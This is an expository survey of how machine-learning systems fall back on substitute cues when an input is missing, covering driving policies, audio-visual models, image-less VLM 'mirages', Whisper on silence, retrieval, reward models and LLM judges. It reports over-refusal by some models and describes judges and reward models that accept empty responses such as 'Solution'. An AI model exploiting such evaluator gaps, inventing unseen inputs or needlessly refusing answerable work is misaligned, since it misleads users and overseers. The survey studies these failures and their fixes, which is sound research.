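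*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports this reliance on a substitute cue in a driving policy tested in a realistic city simulator. The policy received a camera image and the car's current speed. In the training data, a car that was standing still nearly always stayed still a moment later, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which the paper calls the inertia problem. The share of test drives that failed this way rose with the hours of training data.

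When a car is stopped at a red light, the light turning green is a natural conflict test. The camera image now indicates that the car should go, while its speed of zero is associated with staying stopped. If the car doesn't move, the policy is following the speed. The camera still works, so this is a standing shortcut. If the camera failed on a straight, empty road, the same policy might keep driving much as before, and an observer could mistake that for a switch to the speed cue.

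Taking the extra input away has had mixed results:

- **Driving in a video game.** In an experiment by Wang and colleagues that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, the policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. The policy without them averaged 3.38 collisions instead of 6.49, and scored 269 instead of 145 for distance. The collision counts varied widely between runs.
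- **A simulated two-legged walker.** Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Their policy earned a reward of 592 with two frames and only 363 with one, because a single frame does not show how fast the joints are moving. They then trained the policy to discard only what its internal features revealed about the last action beyond what the next action required. Together with a general limit on the information it could pass on, this raised the reward to 1,296. The expert earned 2,428.
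- **City driving.** Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input, because the policy needed it to judge when to brake or accelerate. Instead they trained the network to predict the speed from the image as well, which pushed it to pick up visual signs of motion. In an unfamiliar town and weather, successful drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and some cars still failed to restart.

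Removing a past action from the input takes away a bad cue, but also useful information. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the system's starting state to try to choose more carefully which inputs to mask. They tested the method on two simple control tasks, not on driving.

These experiments all used small policies in simulation. They show that a learned driving policy can keep driving based on its own motion, but they are not evidence about what Tesla's cars did in glare.

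### Answering questions about sound from the picture

The clearest recent evidence separating the two mechanisms comes from models that take in images, sound and text together. Someone plays such a model a video clip and asks whether a cello can be heard. In most clips where a cello can be heard, it is also on screen, so the picture is a good substitute cue for the soundtrack.

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, broke that link by recombining real clips. They paired clips that had different answers to the same question, such as one with a cello and one with a trumpet. They kept both original clips and made two swapped versions, one with the cello picture and the trumpet sound and the other with the trumpet picture and the cello sound. For each of the four, they computed a margin, which is the model's log-probability for one answer minus its log-probability for the other.

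The effect of the sound, *E*<sub>A</sub>, is the average change in the margin when the sound is swapped and the picture stays the same. The effect of the picture, *E*<sub>V</sub>, is the average change when only the picture is swapped. The picture's share of the total is then

|*E*<sub>V</sub>| / (|*E*<sub>A</sub>| + |*E*<sub>V</sub>|).

For a question about sound this share should be 0. A model that ignored the sound would score 1.

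Across 65 groups of questions about sound, the share averaged 0.478 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.498 for HumanOmniV2, which other developers built from Qwen2.5-Omni, and 0.554 for the unrelated MiniCPM-o-2.6. In Qwen2.5-Omni, swapping the picture and swapping the sound each changed the odds between the two answers about fivefold. On questions about the picture, where the ideal share is 1, the three models scored between 0.72 and 0.80, so they took some account of what the question asked.

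These models belong in the third row of the table. The soundtrack had some effect on their answers, but they were already relying on the picture while the sound was available. When the two disagreed, another version of Qwen2.5-Omni that Ma and Lin trained gave the answer the sound supported in only 43.1% of cases. If the soundtrack of an ordinary clip failed, such a model could keep answering from the picture.

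Removing one medium at a time would not have shown this as clearly. A silent clip shows the picture's effect when no sound competes with it, but not when one does. Benchmark scores without images, which researchers often report for vision-language models, have the same limitation.

Ma and Lin then trained the model on the recombined clips, with the sound determining the right answer to every question about sound. On held-out questions, the picture's share fell by 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224, and the model's answers matched the sound 13.7 percentage points more often when sound and picture conflicted. Accuracy on questions about sound also rose from 64.2% to 72.3% on a separate set of ordinary clips. When they trained on clips with one medium missing instead of swapped, the picture's share remained about twice as high as with the full set of combinations.

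## What do models say when the image, the audio or the document is missing?

Vision-language models often describe images they never received. Speech recognisers produce sentences from silent audio, and systems that consult documents often answer wrongly when the documents lack the answer. How often this happens depends heavily on the prompt. In one study, a common instruction raised the rate at which most models described missing images to between 90% and 100%. In another, models that were told how to decline did so at least 95% of the time when a necessary figure was missing.

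### Questions sent without their images

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University named the mirage effect in March 2026. To measure it, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, retinal photographs, number plates, floor plans and paintings. They sent each question without an image or further instructions. A typical question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

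GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. It averaged more than 60% across the categories for the leading models in the test, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some newer versions had higher rates than the models they replaced. All of these models date from 2025, and the newer ones their makers have since released may behave differently.

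The invented details were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro read a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook features. GPT-5 also wrote a chest X-ray report under the standard headings and found nothing wrong.

The judge checked only whether a reply admitted that the image was missing or expressed doubt, so it would also count a general answer that described no image as a mirage. That may inflate the rate somewhat. Ahmed and colleagues used a stricter judge, which compared each reply with a caption of the image the model had received, and they validated it against 420 human labels. They gave models blank or wrong images instead of none. Before any retraining, their ten models had mirage rates between 45% and 88%, so the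 lenient judge probably doesn't explain the high rates in Phantom-0.

Asadi and colleagues then repeated the test with an instruction that developers often use because it improves accuracy when there is an image: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." The instruction presupposes an image, and although there was none, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

Adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one had a similar effect. Asadi and colleagues had noticed that models acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through an API, the direct connection that other software uses, and suspected that the chat interfaces had extra safeguards. With the line added, the chat interfaces produced mirages at rates similar to those of the APIs.

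That line was false, so these results partly measure how readily a model accepts a false statement about its input. But the same fault could occur in practice, since the surrounding software may still report one attachment when an upload fails.

### Which diagnoses the models invented

The requests about a skin mole, a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram and a pathology slide all contained the same false line. Gemini-3-Pro tended to diagnose disease for all five kinds of image. Its common diagnoses included carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

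Asadi and colleagues take this as a bias towards alarming interpretations under uncertainty. Some of it may come from the wording of the request, which was for a "final diagnosis", something people seldom ask for when nothing is wrong. The medical images in training data also probably show disease more often than a random patient's would, since textbooks and case reports mostly illustrate disease.

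Models can lean the other way when asked whether one particular finding is present. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, most models without an X-ray answered "no" far more often than "yes". The researchers also replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. The multimodal models that normally used the image then answered "no" whenever they gave an answer. Gemma-4-26B mostly declined, replying 1,562 times that it could not answer "because there is no chest". A comparison model that worked from the image alone answered "yes" in 84% of the cases where it was shown the cat.

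Answering "no" is a sensible guess in such a test, because any one finding is absent from most X-rays. A leading question can still produce a "yes". In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Gemma3-4B received a blank image and the question "is there airspace consolidation on the left side?" It replied that there appeared to be some consolidation, which is a sign of pneumonia.

Models also report disease that isn't there when the image is present. *HalluCXR* (2026) analysed 15,408 outputs and found that five of six vision-language models reported abnormalities on normal chest X-rays, with near-perfect confidence. Gemini-3-Pro's melanoma diagnoses may therefore be due less to the missing photograph than to a general tendency to report abnormalities.

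An invented "normal" result could be more dangerous for the patient than an invented disease. Someone falsely diagnosed with melanoma will probably see a doctor, who can look at the mole, but someone told that their lungs are clear has no reason to do anything, even if the model never received the X-ray.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Developers usually measure how well a model understands images by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran six such benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. They define a mirage score as

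mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

MicroVQA, for example, is a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of them correctly with the images and 43.8% (456 questions) without them. Its mirage score on this benchmark, the second accuracy divided by the first, is therefore about 71%.

Across the six benchmarks, four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

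The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD benchmark has 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and a model that got 80% right with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. MicroVQA offers up to five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right and give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of about 33%. Its actual score was 71%, far above that. If we count only accuracy above chance, GPT-5.1 kept about 57% of it without the images.

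Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Counts elsewhere in their paper don't fit this for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA. The model answered 335 questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, and adding the images raised its accuracy to 68.8%, a gain of 36.7 points.

Most of the benchmark prompts also told the model to select exactly one answer. A model that followed this instruction could not decline, so a high mirage score is weak evidence of how often the model would fail to tell a user that an image was missing. The score is better evidence about the questions, many of which a model can answer without the image.

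The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the benchmark's public training set with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-ray showed, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

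The small model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it probably didn't learn the test answers in its original training. It must have found patterns in the wording of the questions and options. Such patterns could come from the language models that help write many benchmarks.

The comparison with the radiologists was uneven, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and the radiologists presumably had not. The result does show that a score above the radiologists' on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. As with the one-sentence classifiers for natural language inference, it doesn't show that the large models got their scores the way the small one did.

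### Why telling the model to guess lowered its accuracy

Benchmark builders often check whether a question needs its image by removing the image and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this check with an ordinary mirage, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The model had no image in either condition. In the guessing condition, they also told the model that the image "has been removed for this question" and asked it to take its best guess based on its knowledge and give a reason.

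The added instruction gave the model more accurate information about its situation, but accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. With the instruction, GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 academic subjects, better in five and equally well in two. If the instruction made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split that uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. When told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the information stated in the question. Otherwise, it constructs a plausible image, which somehow lets it use subtler patterns in the question. If they are right, the usual guessing check underestimates how many questions models can answer without the image. This is partly why their method for cleaning benchmarks doesn't tell the models that the image is missing. They acknowledge that they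 have not identified the mechanism inside the model.

There are simpler explanations. The added instruction revealed that the image was missing, but it also asked for an answer based on knowledge, with a reason. If the correct option in a benchmark tends to be the longest, a model can exploit that pattern when it only has to choose. When it must also give a reason, it can hardly cite the option's length, so it may pick an option it can justify instead. The guessing prompt also still contained the original instruction to answer from the image, which conflicted with the added one. A cleaner experiment would add only the statement that the image is missing.

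Memorization could also contribute. The benchmarks are public, so some of their questions are probably in the training data. A prompt in the usual format may help a model recall an answer, and an unusual sentence in the middle may make recall harder. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose on two benchmarks when the prompt named the dataset, which supports this explanation.

A third possibility is that describing an imaginary image helps the model work out an answer. If a question gives a patient's age and symptoms, writing out what the scan would probably show may lead the model towards the most likely diagnosis. Ahmed and colleagues give a similar account, in which a model answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. This would only require the model to reason better when it has more detail to draw on, without a separate mode.

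These explanations are compatible, and the experiment used a single model, so it can't decide between them.

None of this shows how much a model relies on an image when it has one, because mirage scores are measured with the image removed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a mirage directly from the output when an image is present. It compares each reply with the one the model gives without the image, and treats the result only as a proxy.

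The same caution applies to degraded images. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degrades medical images step by step to find the point at which answers across the test set stop being reliable. It then counts how often a model still commits to an answer at that point, and calls this an operational mirage. Some of these answers are still correct, and the paper warns that the label alone does not prove an answer unsupported.

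### School mathematics problems without their figures

Croteau and Heffernan, in *Seeing Is Solving*, tested what models do when a missing image makes a problem unsolvable. They collected 376 mathematics problems for American pupils in grades 6 to 8 whose figures contained information missing from the text. Six models from OpenAI and xAI attempted each problem three times with the figure and three times without it, for a total of 1,128 attempts per model in each condition.

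| Model | Declined without the figure | Declined with the figure | Solved with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 97.7% | 15.6% | 42.6% |
| gpt-4o | 96.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% |
| grok-2-vision | 95.4% | 6.7% | 34.0% |
| grok-4 | 98.9% | 31.7% | 40.2% |
| o3 | 97.6% | 19.1% | 52.4% |
| o4-mini | 96.1% | 10.7% | 57.7% |

(A model solved a problem if it was right in at least two of the three attempts.)

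The models rarely answered when the figure was missing, but one of their answers is a good example of using a substitute cue. In the problem, a pupil bends wire around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle to make a picture frame, and the question asks for the wire's perimeter. The figure shows the wire forming semicircular bumps, so the answer is 62.8 inches. Without the figure, o3 once used the formula for a plain rectangle and answered 36. On the same problem, grok-4 declined to answer and asked for the figure or a description of the wire's path.

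These results look very different from those on Phantom-0, and the prompt is the most obvious reason. The models in Phantom-0 got only the question, while Croteau and Heffernan asked for each solution in a fixed format with a field called "isSolvable". If information was missing, the model was to set the field to false and list what it needed. The prompt therefore indicated that a problem might be unsolvable and gave every model a simple way to report it.

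The kind of question differs too. A question about the fracture in an X-ray has several likely answers, because some fractures are common, whereas a geometry problem without its measurements has none, and its text often shows that something is missing. The choice of models probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-4.1, which declined nearly every problem without its figure, also invented an image in Phantom-0, describing Saturn and its rings when asked to identify a celestial object. Giving the same models the Phantom-0 questions in the mathematics format could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the questions. The prompt probably explains a good part of the difference, since single sentences changed the mirage rate so much in the Stanford tests.

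The middle column of the table shows that grok-4 still declined almost a third of the time when the figure was present and supplied what the text lacked. Many of these refusals are false abstentions, though in some cases the model may really have been unable to make out the figure. The model that declined most often without the figure also declined most often with it, and grok-2-vision declined least often in both cases. Some of the caution is therefore probably a general tendency to decline, in addition to a real response to the missing figure.

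### Speech recognisers and silence

A speech recogniser, which turns recordings into text, loses its main input when nobody is talking and should then output nothing. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, often outputs text anyway.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues first documented this on a large scale in *Careless Whisper* (2024). In spring 2023, they ran 13,140 short recordings of 437 people through Whisper. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a brain injury and often causes long pauses. In 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. The rest of these transcripts was often highly accurate.

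Of the additions, 38% could do harm, for example by inventing violence, a medical condition or a family relationship. One speaker, retelling a story, said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added that he had "killed a number of people". After another speaker trailed off with "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" That phrase presumably came from the captions of online videos. Additions were more common in recordings with longer stretches without voice, which put people with aphasia at greater risk.

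The true rate in these recordings may have been above 1.4%, because Koenecke and colleagues ran each recording through Whisper twice, a few days or weeks apart, and checked only transcripts that differed. They would have missed any phrase that Whisper invented identically both times. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that Whisper tends to fall back on stock phrases, which vary by language, and collected 40,891 of them in 100 languages.

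Later researchers tested recordings without speech. Whisper large-v3, the largest current version, produced words for 61.9% of Zolkepli's 42 clips of room noise, 97.0% of 600 clips of music and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, it produced output for every clip.

Other measurements of the same model vary widely. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports invented text on 86.88% of its non-speech recordings. An earlier study, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025), got some text on 40.3%, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rate depends on which sounds are used and what counts as output.

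The source of the recordings matters more. Zolkepli searched existing collections for clips on which Whisper got stuck repeating itself or wrote words where a separate detector found no speech. Whisper did one or the other on 54.70% of clips in AudioSet, which contains uncut audio from YouTube, but on only 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but cuts its clips to the speech. A developer who tested Whisper only on GigaSpeech would conclude that these failures are rare.

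Zolkepli attributes the failure to Whisper's design. One part of the model encodes the audio, and another, in effect a language model, writes text based on that encoding. When the audio provides little evidence, the second part writes text that is likely in general. To output nothing, it has to stop immediately, and it is bad at doing so.

Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text in smaller tests of competing speech recognisers, according to The Freelance's *Don't Whisper it*. However, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer competitors (Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR) produced text for 25% to 29% of a set of recordings that should have yielded none. The researchers chose these recordings to provoke this error, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

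A speech recogniser can be made to write less on non-speech audio, but it may then miss real speech. One version of Whisper, which the Malaysian company Mesolitica trained further on data that included non-speech audio, wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-noise clips and 9.3% of the other sounds. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58.0% of clips of repeated speech. This is another form of false abstention, and it is just as hard to notice, because a reader of the transcript cannot know that a sentence is missing.

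Zolkepli got a better balance by also training on clips in which a synthetic voice spoke the stock phrases, so the model had to learn whether "thank you for watching" was in the audio. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

### Documents that lack the answer

Many language models answer questions using retrieval, in which a search program finds related passages and adds them to the prompt. The model is supposed to answer from these passages, so they are the primary signal, and what the model learned in training is the substitute. A retrieval failure is harder to spot than a missing image because the search nearly always returns something, usually on the right subject.

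Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, distinguish relevant context from sufficient context. The context, meaning the retrieved passages, is sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the difference with a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't name the laboratory.

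Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult questions in this way. The context was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, enough context | Declined, enough context | Wrong, too little context | Declined, too little context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
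| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

When the context was insufficient, all five models declined to answer far more often, but they still gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable model when it had enough information, but more than a third of its answers were wrong when it didn't. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so each one accounts for about two percentage points, and the smaller differences between models mean little.

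Documents that don't contain enough information to answer a question may be worse than no documents. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no documents and to 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. They suggest that the mere presence of documents increases a model's confidence. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the first figure appears to cover all the questions in a dataset and the second only those for which the search had failed, which are likely to be harder. But for Mistral 7B, another small model, the share of wrong answers fell when it got documents, from 63.6% to 59.4% on one dataset and from 60.4% to 44.2% on another.

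Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer less often once they had documents. On FreshQA, a dataset of questions about recent or changing facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them. The documents were sufficient to answer 77.4% of the questions, so a good system should have shown a large drop.

On ordinary benchmarks, the models often answered correctly without sufficient context, and the strongest did so between 35% and 62% of the time. They had learned many of the answers in training. Some questions allowed only "yes" or "no", and others needed one further fact that the model could supply itself. Declining whenever the context is insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

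More recent models can make the opposite mistake and decline too many questions. *MuninAI* (2026) tested two newer Qwen models on questions about scientific papers, first with the question alone and then with the five best search results. Adding the search results raised the share of questions declined from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. When the right paper was not among the results, the models apparently treated the information as unavailable instead of falling back on what they knew, and they lost some correct answers as a result.

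This is the opposite of the earlier finding, but the questions and prompts differed as well as the models, so it doesn't prove that newer models are generally more cautious. Some abstentions also came without an explanation. In one set of runs, the model ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

A system can also wrongly decline to answer when the search has succeeded. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were cases where it declined to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

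Some models decline by giving a false reason. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 14 model families on questions whose answers appear only in web pages published after the models' training data ends. Without retrieval, 32.4% of the replies denied the premise of the question, for instance by treating a recent event as if it had not happened. Nine of the 14 families did this more often than they replied that they did not know. With one round of retrieval, premise denials fell to 13.8%, and most families mainly replied that they did not know. A premise denial avoids inventing an answer, but it makes a false claim about the world when the model only lacks information.

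## What does a reward model score when the context is missing?

A standard reward model outputs only a number, so it cannot reply that it is unable to answer, as a language model can when an image or document is missing. It scores an answer whether it is given the right question, a different question, or no question. Experiments show that reward models do respond to the question, but much of the difference between two answers' scores can come from the answers alone, and that part remains when the question is missing.

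### How a reward model learns to score

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer that a person or another model preferred. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number. That number is the reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The most common training method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

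P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B))</sup>).

Training raises this probability for the answers labelled as better. Developers then use the scores to pick the best of several answers or as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains another model to produce high-scoring answers.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the training loss unchanged. A score of −3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and no particular score can stand for "cannot judge".

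The formula doesn't require the model to use the prompt, either. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different examples in a dataset typically contain different pairs of answers. The training data seldom includes the same two answers under another prompt that reverses the preference, so the model can often fit the labels from features of the answers alone, such as their length.

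### A score in two parts

Suppose the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a sum, *r*(*x*, *y*) = *s*(*y*) + *m*(*x*, *y*), where *s* depends only on the answer and *m* measures how well the answer fits the prompt. A user asks, "Is 17 prime? Answer in one word." Answer A is "Yes." Answer B is a tidy paragraph that explains prime numbers and concludes that 17 is one.

| Answer | *s* | *m* with the prompt | Reward with the prompt | Reward if *m* is 0 for both |
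|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one word | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B, a paragraph | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With the prompt, A scores 0.8 higher than B, so the formula gives a 69% probability that A is preferred. If a fault removes the prompt and *m* no longer separates the answers, B scores 1.2 higher than A, and the probability that B is preferred is 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.2</sup>), or about 77%.

The model's preference has reversed, and it is stronger than the correct preference was. Checking the strength of that preference would not reveal the error, just as a confidence check would have accepted the lane line that Autosteer followed to the barrier.

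If the user had asked for an explanation, B would have been the better answer, and the score without the prompt would have been right by luck. People often prefer fuller answers, so *s* can be a good substitute cue in ordinary cases.

The sum is a simplification. A missing prompt might also change *m* unpredictably. Mao and colleagues use the same additive form and acknowledge that it may not suit every reward model.

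### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two datasets used to train it. They kept each pair of answers and replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The gap between the two answers' scores stayed centred on its original value, which suggests that most of the gap came from the answers.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also swapped prompts, but they scored one answer at a time, under its own prompt and four random others. Across six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the answer's own prompt gave the highest score 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When they replaced every answer with a fixed reply ("Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help."), the figure fell to between 19% and 21%, as expected for a reply that fits no particular prompt.

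So reward models do use the prompt, and the two results are compatible. Suppose a wrong prompt lowers *m* by 3 for both answers in a pair. Each answer then scores much lower, and the Poolwise test measures this drop. Mao and colleagues measured the gap between the two answers, which *s* still determines.

A harder version of the Poolwise test used three related tasks as the alternatives, so chance was 25%. Two models favoured the original prompt 43% and 47% of the time even with the fixed reply, so part of their apparent match came from the prompt itself.

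The low scores under wrong prompts suggest that an unusually low score could warn of lost context, but what counts as low varies between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept the top 30% of answers in one half of a dataset. On a second dataset, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Training on ratings instead of pairs ties the scores to the rating scale, and it improved the selection of good answers across prompts. But a model trained on ratings still returns a rating when the prompt is missing.

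Their closest test to a lost prompt put one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", in place of every prompt. Before the change, a model's average score for the answers to a prompt had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human rating. Afterwards the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.15. Yet the scores did not collapse to a common value. On a related dataset, differences between the groups of answers accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores before the change and 44% to 59% after it. Someone looking only at the spread of the scores would have had little reason to suspect a fault. (These correlations concern averages for each prompt, so they don't show how often the models would have picked the wrong answer from a pair.)

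When the researchers removed only the earlier turns of a conversation and kept the user's last message, the final answer's score still moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all 17 models they scored.

### Reducing the part that ignores the prompt

Mao and colleagues estimate the prompt-free part of a gap by considering many prompts that could have produced the same two answers. They search for the constant that makes the average preference 50–50 when subtracted from the gap under each prompt. Any remaining preference must come from the prompt. During training, they postpone pairs with a large prompt-free gap and concentrate on the rest.

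One test of the method used a dataset built so that the longer answer was preferred 80% of the time. A reward model trained the ordinary way quickly learned to prefer longer answers. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 50.6% to 55.8%. In a larger experiment on ordinary preference data with an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the average from 72% to 82%.

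*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the answer. The decoder could distinguish a preferred answer from a stylistic rewrite of it with up to 87.7% accuracy, but could not distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. It could therefore help check whether an answer fits its prompt, but could not replace the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* instead separates the features inside a reward model that should determine the score from those that should not, such as length.

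### Scoring answers about an image without the image

Some reward models score answers to questions about images. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on three preference datasets and removed the images from training, testing or both. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
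|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Removing the images lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points on average. The models in the second row were trained with images and tested without them, and they kept nearly all their accuracy. If the images failed to load during testing, it would be hard to tell from the score alone.

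The text-only cues did not carry over well to other data. When Li and colleagues tested each model on the two datasets it had not been trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on its own test set but 47.8% on another, slightly worse than guessing.

POVID's rejected answers are good answers with invented details inserted, which helps explain this, because a model could learn to penalise superfluous description without checking the picture. The preferred answer was also the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID's pairs, compared with 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a rule that favours shorter answers would usually be right on POVID and wrong on RLHF-V. But length was not the main cue, because text-only models stayed highly accurate when Li and colleagues balanced length.

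The researchers also split the unfamiliar test data by whether a text-only model got each pair right. The full models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may have been harder, which is also a problem for the similar split in the work on sentence pairs. Still, a difference that large suggests that the full models relied heavily on the text.

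Their correction uses the text-only model during training. For each pair, it computes

weight = text-only loss ÷ (text-only loss + full model's loss).

If the text-only loss is 0.1 and the full model's is 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.25. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, it gets 0.75. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that are hard to judge from the text alone. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell by 1.2 points on familiar ones. The corrected model makes better use of an image, but it still has no output that indicates when the image is missing.

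### Judges that accept an empty answer

Developers also use ordinary language models as judges. In one common arrangement, the judge reads a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and replies "YES" if the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested what happens when the question and reference are present but the response has no content.

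They used ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:", on five sets of questions. The general-purpose judges had instructions to reply "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives the percentage of empty responses that each judge accepted, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst |
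|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. The last two are versions of Qwen2.5-7B that researchers trained to check answers. For Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples that consisted only of the opening sentence of a solution, all labelled "NO". The 160,000 ordinary examples used for Multi-sub RM produced most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B, and the extra 20,000 nearly eliminated the remaining errors. Master-RM also agreed with human judges about as well as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

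Hiding the question from the judge also helped. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 87.6% of the empty responses when it saw the question and none when it saw only the response and the reference. This may be because a judge that sees the question works out the answer itself, finds that it matches the reference, and credits the response with it. But on a set of more open-ended questions, hiding the question reduced acceptance only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to assess such answers.

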